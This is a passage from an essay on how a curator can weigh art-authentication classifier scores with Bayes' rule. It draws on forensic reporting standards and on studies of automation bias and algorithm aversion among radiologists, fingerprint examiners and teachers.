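A simpler classifier might only accept or reject. One that accepts 95 per cent of genuine works and 5 per cent of works by others has a false-rejection rate and a false-acceptance rate of 5 per cent each. Its developers could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy whatever proportion of the pictures is genuine. An acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. With a prior of 2 per cent, 1,000 pictures include 20 genuine works, of which the classifier accepts 19, and 980 others, of which it accepts 49. Only 19 of the 68 accepted pictures, or 28 per cent, are genuine. With a prior of 50 per cent, it accepts 475 genuine works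 and 25 others, so 95 per cent of the accepted pictures are genuine.

For Maar's panel, the realistic alternative is a painter from the master's studio, and the classifier may well accept 30 per cent of the studio's pictures. The ratio then drops to 95/30, or about 3.2.

| Prior | After acceptance, if 5% of the alternatives pass | After acceptance, if 30% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 6% |
| 50% | 95% | 76% |

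If the alternatives are an even mixture of studio pictures and strangers' work, 17.5 per cent of them pass and the ratio is 5.4.

Rejections work the same way. Against strangers, a rejection has a ratio of 5/95, so it divides the odds by 19. A picture with excellent documents and a prior of 99 per cent would still be 84 per cent likely to be genuine after a rejection, so a curator who keeps the attribution may have taken the algorithm's result into account.

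The ratio is itself uncertain. If the 5 per cent false-acceptance rate comes from one mistake on 20 pictures, the true rate could be anything from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, and the likelihood ratio anything from about 4 to more than 700.

### Treating attribution as verification

Designers of fingerprint and face-recognition systems already report errors in this form, because these systems also have to check whether a sample comes from the person claimed. In *Verification of historical sketches via one-class learning on compact feature representations*, Ugail, Ritch-Frel and colleagues (2026) propose the same for drawings. They trained a separate small network for each of ten artists, using 20 drawings by that artist and none by anyone else. The program takes five measurements of a drawing, such as its contrast and the complexity of its edges. The network compresses these into two numbers,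 then estimates the original five from those two. A large error in the estimates means the drawing is unlike the artist's others, and the program rejects it if the error exceeds a threshold.

They then tested each network on nine further drawings by its artist and 81 by the other nine artists. Overall, the false-acceptance rate was 2.6 per cent and the false-rejection rate was 22.2 per cent. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from their counts.

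| Network and alternative | Genuine drawings accepted | Others accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten artists | 70 of 90 | 21 of 810 | 30 |
| Raphael, against all nine others | 9 of 9 | 5 of 81 | 16 |
| Raphael, against Michelangelo | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 |
| Guercino, against all nine others | 2 of 9 | 7 of 81 | 2.6 |
| Guercino, against Michelangelo | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0.33 |

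The Raphael rows are close to the invented figures of 19 and 3.2. An acceptance by the Raphael network is fairly strong evidence for Raphael when the rivals are Constable and Whistler, but weak evidence when the rival is Michelangelo. If the only candidates are Guercino and Michelangelo, an acceptance by the Guercino network makes Michelangelo more likely. These ratios are very rough because there are only nine drawings per artist. The true rate at which the Raphael network accepts Michelangelos could be anywhere from 7 to 70 per cent.

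Stating both error rates also shows how the threshold trades one kind of error against the other. Ugail and colleagues chose a strict threshold because they considered accepting a wrong drawing worse than rejecting a genuine one. A still stricter threshold cut false acceptances to 1.5 per cent, but it also cut the share of genuine drawings accepted from 78 to 71 per cent. They expected the threshold they chose to reject about 5 per cent of an artist's own drawings, but it rejected 22 per cent, probably in part because 20 drawings are too few to show how much an artist's work varies. None of the test drawings was a deliberate forgery, so the false-acceptance rate for forgeries is unknown.

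### Where the prior comes from

Institutions that rule on one artist know roughly what share of submissions turn out to be genuine. The Van Gogh Museum receives 200 to 500 enquiries a year and could not attribute 99 per cent of them to Van Gogh, according to Hyperallergic's *Garage Sale Portrait Is Not a Van Gogh Original, Museum Says*. Jane Kallir, who compiled Egon Schiele's catalogue raisonné, writes in The Art Newspaper (2026) that about 95 per cent of the more than 100 works submitted to the Kallir Research Institute each year are fakes, forgeries or misattributions. An acceptance with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise the probability that an average submission is genuine from about 1 to 16 per cent for Van Gogh and from about 5 to 50 per cent for Schiele.

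These rates apply only to the group of pictures they came from. The Van Gogh Museum had more than 500 requests in 2021 and now handles about 35 a year, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Painting found at Minnesota garage sale is not a real Van Gogh*. Owners must now apply through an accredited dealer or auction house, as the museum's *New procedure* explains. Dealers presumably turn away the hopeless cases, so the share of genuine works among the 35 may be well above 1 per cent.

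The rates also depend on the experts' own verdicts. The museum rejected *Elimar*, a portrait from a Minnesota garage sale, and the portrait's owner, LMI Group, alleges that the museum has wrongly turned down Van Goghs four times. Even if LMI is right about all four, those errors would barely change a rate based on hundreds of enquiries a year. A persistent bias against one kind of picture would matter more, and it would not show up in the overall rate.

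In *The transparent connoisseur*, a column first published in 2002, the art historian Gary Schwartz (2014) suggests making such priors public by having the Van Gogh Museum send every applicant a table of what past submissions turned out to be. In his made-up sample figures, only 6 of 3,115 submissions, fewer than one in 500, are demonstrably or presumably by Van Gogh. Most of the rest are later copies, and among the 384 objects from the nineteenth century Van Gogh's share is 1.6 per cent. On these figures, a laboratory test that dated a picture to that century would raise its prior about eightfold.

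Provenance can raise the prior much further. A panel that matches an entry in the artist's account book has a far higher prior than the average submission, although the match may be loose. Each fact can be counted only once, so if Maar has used the entry to set her prior, she cannot later multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for it.

A classifier's developer is badly placed to choose the prior, because it usually knows little about where a picture has been and its training set already contains an arbitrary prior. In the Rubens study by Afifi and colleagues, 85 of the 141 paintings were by Rubens, and a network trained on such a set tends to build that 60 per cent into its scores. An owner has a reason to choose a high prior. The person who will answer for the attribution is best placed to set it, in writing and before seeing the score, preferably as a range. If Maar starts between 20 and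 50 per cent, an acceptance with a ratio of 3.2 takes her to between 44 and 76 per cent. "Studio of" is more likely at the lower end and the master at the upper, so she needs better evidence about the panel before changing the label.

### How forensic scientists report evidence

Courts divide the work in a similar way. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, tells experts to report how much more probable their observations are under one account than under the other. The judge or jury then weighs all the evidence together. An expert who moves from "this finding is 19 times more probable if he did it" to "he is 19 times more likely to have done it than not" commits the prosecutor's fallacy, also called the transposed conditional. Readers make the same error when they take a classifier's 95 per cent accuracy for a 95 per cent probability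 of authorship.

In its guideline on evaluative reports, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) requires experts to consider at least two competing propositions. If nobody can formulate an alternative, the expert must say that the value of the findings is unknown. The alternative must also be the one that matters in the case, and experts may not choose it to make the ratio as large as possible. If the dispute is whether Rubens or his studio painted a picture, a company that compares Rubens with painters in general would break this rule.

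The rule also shows when evidence is weaker than it sounds. LMI Group's 456-page report on *Elimar* notes that the picture fits Van Gogh's other portraits in three-quarters view. Many other painters used that pose, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The Regulator advises against the phrase "consistent with" when only one side has offered an account, because the findings may also be consistent with the alternative.

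ENFSI and the Forensic Science Regulator both translate ratios into words. On ENFSI's sample scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 is weak support, 10 to 100 is moderate, and support becomes strong only above 1,000. On the Regulator's scale, a ratio of up to about 3 is no help. Maar's 3.2 is therefore weak support on the first scale and just above the no-help range on the second. The Regulator also limits how precisely an expert may state a ratio. With a good data set, the expert may give a ratio of ten or more to two significant figures. With limited data, the expert may give only the order of magnitude, and with experience alone, only a verbal opinion that states this basis. Most painting classifiers have limited data, so a vendor could honestly report that an acceptance is "somewhere between three and ten times more probable for the master than for his studio", and add how many studio pictures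 it had tested.

Forensic laboratories can also grade systems that produce likelihood ratios by their log-likelihood-ratio cost, a measure reviewed by van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*. Each genuine item adds a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR) and each false one a penalty of log₂(1 + LR), where LR is the ratio the system reported. The score is the average of the two groups' mean penalties. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. The classifier with 5 per cent errors scores 0.29 against strangers. If its developers still quote the ratios measured on strangers when the alternatives are studio pictures, it scores 0.82, which is little better than having no classifier. Quoting the correct ratios for studio pictures improves this to 0.63.

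The reasoning applies to paintings better than the numbers do. A glass analyst can get more data by breaking more windows and counting the fragments, but nobody can produce more paintings from Rubens's studio.

### Whether authorship can have a probability

Thamm's deeper objection is that authorship is a historical claim. She adopts an axiom that Sonja Drimmer and Christopher Nygren proposed for art history's dealings with AI: "the history of art is not a problem to be solved". On this view, a classifier measures relations between images, and no such measurement amounts to a claim about who painted a work.

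This is a sound objection to reading a score as a verdict, but it does not rule out probabilities of authorship, because such a probability describes the state of someone's evidence. Either the master painted the panel or he did not, just as a suspect either broke the window or did not, so ENFSI defines a subjective probability as a measure of a person's belief. That probability can change whenever the evidence does, as Thamm wants attributions to. Art historians already express such degrees of belief. Sotheby's glossary, for example, defines "attributed to" as "probably by".

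Courts also have to weigh uncertain evidence about who made a work. A buyer sued Christie's over *Odalisque*, a painting sold in 2005 as the work of the Russian artist Boris Kustodiev. According to the Center for Art Law's *London decision on authenticity of a Russian painting*, the High Court judge in London did not think certainty was possible, but decided on the balance of probabilities that somebody else had painted it and allowed the buyer to recover the price. Literary scholars face a similar question about whether Corneille wrote Molière's plays, to which Bozza and Taroni (2025) apply a full Bayesian framework.

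A more serious difficulty is that "by the master or not" may be the wrong pair of propositions for a workshop picture. Bayes' rule can handle more than two. Suppose Maar begins with probabilities of 30 per cent for the master, 50 for his studio and 20 for a later imitator, and the classifier accepts 95 per cent of the master's pictures, 30 per cent of the studio's and 5 per cent of the imitator's. She multiplies each prior by its acceptance rate and rescales the results to add up to 100. After an acceptance, the probabilities are 64 per cent for the master, 34 for the studio and 2 for the imitator. If an X-ray then suggests that the master painted the face and left the hands to an assistant, she has to add that possibility and recalculate all the probabilities.

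## When experts follow a wrong score

Ines Maar can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a score should change her opinion. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment comparing connoisseurs' judgments of disputed paintings with and without a score, so how much scores actually influence them is unknown.

In the closest experiment on pictures, Park, Kang and Kim (2023) tested whether people could tell artists' paintings from imitations made with AI tools, and whether an AI's recommendations or facts about the artists changed their answers. People found the task hard, and the recommendations could help them spot fakes. A Rubens specialist looking at a studio copy has much more knowledge to weigh against a recommendation, so she may respond differently.

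For *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), six art historians judged whether the visual concepts behind a model's choice of style were relevant. They dismissed 29 per cent of 75 such concepts, compared with more than 90 per cent of concepts picked at random. This tested whether experts find a model's reasons sensible, which they may do without following its mistakes. The six agreed only moderately with one another about style, which suggests that outside advice could have swayed them.

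Public disputes can't show when experts follow a wrong score, because experts who object make the news, but a connoisseur who quietly changes her mind after seeing a score leaves no record. The Art Newspaper reports one such dispute, in which an AI analysis judged that a version of Caravaggio's *The Lute Player* long considered a copy was authentic, and rejected another version previously considered authentic. Keith Christiansen, a former curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, disputed both conclusions.

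### What carries over from other fields

The best available evidence comes from radiologists, fingerprint examiners and teachers. Radiologists and fingerprint examiners, like connoisseurs, make skilled visual judgements, often from small differences in form. They also get little feedback. A radiologist may wait years to learn that she missed a cancer, and a fingerprint examiner may never learn whether an identification was right. Connoisseurs get even less feedback, since nobody knows the answer for most old paintings. Experts who rarely learn the truth have little chance to discover when an algorithm errs, so lack of feedback probably contributes to over-reliance among connoisseurs too.

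The working conditions are less similar. Radiologists in a British mammography study typically spent 25 to 34 seconds on a case, whereas Maar can spend months on a panel, order an X-ray and ask colleagues, so she is less likely to accept a score out of haste. She also sees far fewer scores. A radiologist may see an algorithm give dozens of right answers and get used to agreeing with it, but a curator who sees three scores a year is unlikely to form that habit. She will also learn little about the algorithm's weaknesses.

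*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound operators, notes that no comparable experiment has yet given them deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning, so it relies on evidence from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. Attributing paintings differs from these specialties much more than ultrasound does. Experiments in other fields can show which mistakes skilled viewers make and some of the reasons, but we cannot assume that their percentages hold for connoisseurs.

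### Measuring reliance

For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Maar thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the master painted her panel, a well-calibrated tool reports 90 per cent, and she settles on 60. Her weight of advice is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the tool and 1 if she had adopted its figure. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, if she moved from 30 to 40 after advice of 35, her weight would be 2. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) used this measure, among others, with students who were trying to detect AI-generated fake news. They found that the students relied more on GPT-4 than on fellow students.

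A weight of 0.5 is neither good nor bad in itself, because it doesn't reflect whether the advice was right. When researchers know who made the works, they can count how many wrong first judgements the expert corrects when the advice is right, and how many right ones she keeps when the advice is wrong.

Two imaginary curators show why both counts matter. Each judges 100 pictures and at first gets 70 right. For each curator, the algorithm is right about 20 of the 30 pictures they misjudged and wrong about 15 of the 70 they got right.

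| | Curator A | Curator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, out of 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Right answers kept, out of 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Right at the end, out of 100 | 76 | 76 |

Curator B follows the algorithm almost every time, yet finishes with the same accuracy as Curator A. Their habits would matter more with a worse algorithm. If it could correct only 10 of each curator's mistakes and contradicted 25 of each curator's right answers, A would finish with 66 right and B with about 57.

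People can over-rely on an algorithm and still benefit from it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall 9.6. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people responded the same way, accuracy would rise by about 10 points for the whole group and about 8 for students.

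### How often skilled readers follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

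| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The drop overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because Dratsch and colleagues compared them with right ones instead of with unaided reading. Part of the drop comes from losing good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures may not apply directly to products in use.

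In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, a far higher share than a clinic would normally see. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI.

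The same readers did better when the AI wrongly flagged a healthy breast, correctly clearing 39 per cent of these cases, up from 21 per cent unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an example in which the AI gave its false alarms suspicion scores of 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them.

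*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience also protected readers from false alarms. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. An expert can examine the spot marked by a false alarm and dismiss it, but a miss gives her nothing to check. If a similar pattern holds for paintings, Maar will find it easier to resist a wrong claim about the hands in her panel than a wrong score for the whole picture.

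How often readers follow wrong advice varies between studies. In a Milan experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. The ultrasound review also cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. This is worrying for attribution, because owners mostly pay for a score when a picture is hard to attribute.

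### Searching less

One likely reason for these mistakes is that people search less. Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes and found that when the AI had missed a cancer, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when unaided. The change is probably too small to explain the whole drop in detection, but it is in the expected direction. A narrower search can also help. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. A heat map could similarly help a curator if it marks the informative parts of a painting, but if it marks the wrong parts, she may skip the passage that would have revealed the assistant's work.

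Fingerprint examiners narrow their search when a computer ranks the candidates. Their databases compare a mark from a crime scene with millions of stored prints and return a list of the most similar ones, each with a score. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave 23 qualified examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates as part of their normal casework. The examiners did not know they were in a study. Dror and Wertheim put the true match at or near the top or bottom of the list, or left it out. Its position affected how often the examiners missed it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison.

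Wrong identifications clustered at the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), the journal version of the study, reports 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons, or 160 lists per examiner. The examiners thought the cases were real, so it is hard to argue that they were careless because nothing was at stake.

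Some art classifiers, like the one Colizzi and colleagues trained on Rembrandt's circle, also choose among several painters. If such a program ranks Ferdinand Bol first and Carel Fabritius sixth, a curator may compare her picture closely with Bol's work and barely consider Fabritius. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that at least one fingerprint service is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, and calls for more research on whether this would help.

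### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Scores on fingerprint lists seem to have had little anchoring effect on examiners. Dror and Wertheim raised and lowered the scores and found no influence on the examiners' decisions.

Scores can nevertheless change how similar two faces look. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a suspect's photograph with the faces of three candidates whom facial recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the suspect, participants rated the candidate scored 98 at 4.21 on average, the one scored 90 at 3.58 and the one scored 84 at 3.20. When asked to name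 the culprit, however, they chose the three about equally often. Most participants also did badly on a later check of what they remembered about the candidates, so more attentive people might have reacted differently.

Similarity is a connoisseur's main evidence, so a change in how similar two things look to her is serious even if her verdict stays the same. Suppose the score of 0.84 makes the hands in *Old Woman with a Candle* look better to Maar. She may then record their quality as her own observation and combine it with the score that produced it. She would be counting the score twice, and would be unlikely to notice.

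### Borrowed authority and shifted responsibility

A colleague's opinion can also act as an anchor, so anchoring alone would not give algorithms any special influence. To isolate the effect of the source, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and changed only the stated source of the mark. About half read that a colleague had given it, and the others that an AI grader had.

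The mark of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version the pupil had four of five answers right and deserved 8, while in the lenient version the pupil had only one right and deserved 2. A checklist showed the teachers which answers were correct. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points in either version.

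| Proposed mark | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers left errors 22 per cent larger if they thought it came from an AI, after adjusting for their age, subject, county and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 14 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, Goulas and colleagues found no reliable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh marks. The teachers left larger errors when the mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh, whoever they thought had proposed it.

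Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the extra deference to the grader's perceived ability, and a smaller, overlapping part to its perceived responsibility. This explanation is less well supported than the main result. The teachers answered questions about ability and responsibility after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. The paper is also inconsistent, because it reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions but explains the harsh result by higher perceived ability under the AI label.

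The effect was largest among humanities teachers, a group that includes art teachers, and it was also clear among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because the intervals overlap. The checklist made the right mark easy to work out, and each teacher saw only one exercise. Connoisseurs have no such checklist, which could make them rely more on a score or examine the picture more carefully.

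Attitudes to AI may matter as well as expertise. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real, with guidance that was right only half the time. People who viewed AI more favourably were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when they thought the guidance came from an AI. There was no similar effect when they thought it came from people.

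An algorithm's authority can also make an expert more confident without changing her answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees sometimes changed only how sure they were, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Likewise, after a low score, a curator might keep the label "studio of" but become much surer of it without looking at the panel again. Researchers who recorded only the label would miss this change in confidence.

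Experts can also hand over the decision while keeping their own view of the evidence. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, trainees classified some images correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4 per cent of those cases they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow it. The study describes this as delegating responsibility. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations. Maar could delegate responsibility in the same way by writing in her report that an assistant painted the hands and then approving the purchase at the master's price. Fear of lawsuits may add to the temptation, since she could point to a company's report if the decision turned out badly.

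### Mistakes that remain when the algorithm is gone

An algorithm may continue to influence people's judgements after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease that people could diagnose by checking whether a square contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI classified 50 of 60 squares correctly but misclassified all ten that had 40 per cent dark cells. In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten squares, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In a second experiment, people who had used the AI kept making the same mistakes after it was removed.

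In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) then tested whether warnings help. This table gives error rates in two of their three experiments for the type of square the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, told that 80% is correct | 20% | 13% |
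| Experiment 1, told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 3, warned that AI can err | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warned but never given the AI | 4% | 6% |

The wording "20 per cent wrong" produced a clear improvement over saying nothing, but only in the second half of the AI phase. The equivalent "80 per cent correct" produced no clear improvement, though the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. A general warning reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, it made no clear difference while the AI was on, and both groups with the AI did far worse than people without it. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group still differed clearly from people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ clearly from each other, so the evidence that the warning helped is modest.

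People in the first experiment who received no accuracy figures guessed that the AI was wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the true figure of 17 per cent. They still followed it, perhaps because they did not know which squares it got wrong. For the same reason, an overall error rate from a vendor may do little to protect Maar. Knowing that the classifier accepts 30 per cent of studio pictures would help her more.

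Warnings also failed to change how people classified squares with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These squares, which had no right answer, are perhaps the closest equivalent to a disputed painting. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely to follow its bias on these squares than people who had not. A connoisseur's knowledge should be harder to distort, because she built it over decades, while the participants had learned a simple rule minutes earlier. But she might also use the same classifier for years with little feedback. If developers trained it on a catalogue that wrongly left out a master's unusual works, she could learn to reject such works too and pass the mistake on through her own catalogue.

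Experts could also lose skill through lack of practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies before AI assistance became routine and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics point out that the two groups of patients differed, so the decline may have another cause.

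### Low scores on genuine paintings

The teachers deferred to the supposed AI most clearly when it was too strict. Nobody has tested whether connoisseurs would do the same, so we can only infer it. The closest equivalent of a harsh mark is a low score for a painting the master really made. If people take strictness as a sign of competence, a curator may question a score of 0.84 for a doubtful panel more closely than one of 0.21 for an accepted panel. Art historians have sometimes leaned towards strictness themselves, as when disagreement within the Rembrandt Research Project led it to reject paintings.

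Following a wrong low score may also do more lasting damage than following a wrong high one. A newly promoted picture attracts buyers, rival scholars and laboratory tests, any of which may expose the mistake, while a demoted picture may go into storage, where few people will look at it again.

The comparison may not hold. The teachers had nothing to gain from a high mark, whereas a museum that owns a picture, or a dealer who is selling it, usually wants a high score. The mammography results also complicate the comparison, because those readers followed the AI when it found nothing but often dismissed its false alarms. For paintings, the score that corresponds to finding nothing depends on the task. If Maar is searching a storeroom for lost works by the master, it is a low score, and she may stop looking when she sees one. If she is checking the museum's accepted works for fakes, it is a high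 score. The mammography study therefore suggests that she will rely too much on low scores in the storeroom and on high scores in the galleries, while the teacher study suggests that she will rely too much on low scores in both places.

An experiment could settle this by showing connoisseurs pictures of known authorship with wrong scores, some too high and some too low, and randomly labelling each score as a colleague's or an algorithm's. Half of the participants would look for lost originals and half for fakes. The effect may be small, since Vicente and Matute found no robust difference between an AI that gave false positives and one that gave false negatives. Goulas and colleagues assigned about 340 teachers to each label for the harsh mark alone. Hardly any old master has that many specialists, so each specialist would have to judge dozens of pictures.

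## When experts disregard a sound score

Long before anyone tested radiologists with wrong AI suggestions, psychologists worried that experts were disregarding sound statistical predictions. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted better than people did. A later review of 136 studies found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10 per cent. Experts were still often unwilling to use them, though for decades the evidence of this was mostly anecdotal.

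### Abandoning an algorithm that errs

This reluctance is usually called algorithm aversion, a name that comes from experiments on forecasting by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Algorithm Aversion* reports five studies with 2,367 people. In three, participants used application files to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model used the same information, and people's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 per cent larger for the states.

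Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, randomly assigned groups in four of the studies saw the model's past results, the person's, both or neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model outperform the person. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in themselves fell only from 2.70 to 2.47 when they saw their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

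These participants learned the right answer after every practice forecast, whereas a connoisseur mostly learns whether the score matches her own opinion. A classifier looks just as wrong to her when it rejects a picture that the catalogue wrongly accepts as when it rejects a documented altarpiece, so she may lose confidence in the tool because of the catalogue's mistake. Even a real error is weak evidence against the tool by itself, because a classifier that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine works has a 64 per cent chance of rejecting at least one of the first 20 genuine works she tries.

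### Laypeople who follow, professionals who don't

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then suggested 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and let them revise their guesses. Participants moved 45 per cent of the way towards the suggestion if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent if they thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 88 per cent chose to base a bonus on a model's estimate rather than a stranger's, but only 66 per cent chose the model's estimate over their own.

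Logg and colleagues asked 70 people working in US national security and 301 members of the public four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals moved their answers less than 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, whatever its label. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets, puts the usual shift at 32 to 48 per cent, depending on how good the adviser sounds.

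The professionals discounted advice from people as well, so they were reluctant to take any advice, not just an algorithm's. The accuracy comparison also covers only three forecasts, and one piece of advice was poor. It gave a 12 per cent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did on 29 December.

Recent reviews give little support to the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no personal treatment. When either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average reluctance toward AI of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers, and think research methods produced some of it.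 *From Tools to Agents*, which covered over 119,000 people, also found a small and shrinking reluctance. In Antoniou's experiment (*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, 2025), participants did not favour answers labelled as economists' over those labelled as chatbots'.

These reviews mainly cover which source people prefer, and preferring a human is a mistake only when the human is less accurate. But they do suggest that connoisseurs might resist a classifier because those who doubt its ability and think every picture needs individual treatment meet both conditions for aversion.

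### Two readings of the same X-ray

Radiology provides better evidence about experts. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied what else the radiologists received: the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI that had only the X-ray, both, or neither. A reading counted as correct if it matched the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, so accuracy here means agreement with other experts, as it does with a catalogue raisonné.

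The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of its predictions and theirs would have outperformed 86 per cent of them. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

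To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two exponents:

odds after the AI's prediction = (odds from own reading)^*d* × (likelihood ratio of the prediction)^*b*

Both exponents are 1 for someone who weighs the evidence correctly. The radiologists' estimated exponents were 0.88 for *d* and 0.26 for *b*, so they gave the AI far too little weight. If Ines Maar did the same, an acceptance with a likelihood ratio of 19 would count as only about 2.2, and one with a ratio of 3.2 as about 1.4.

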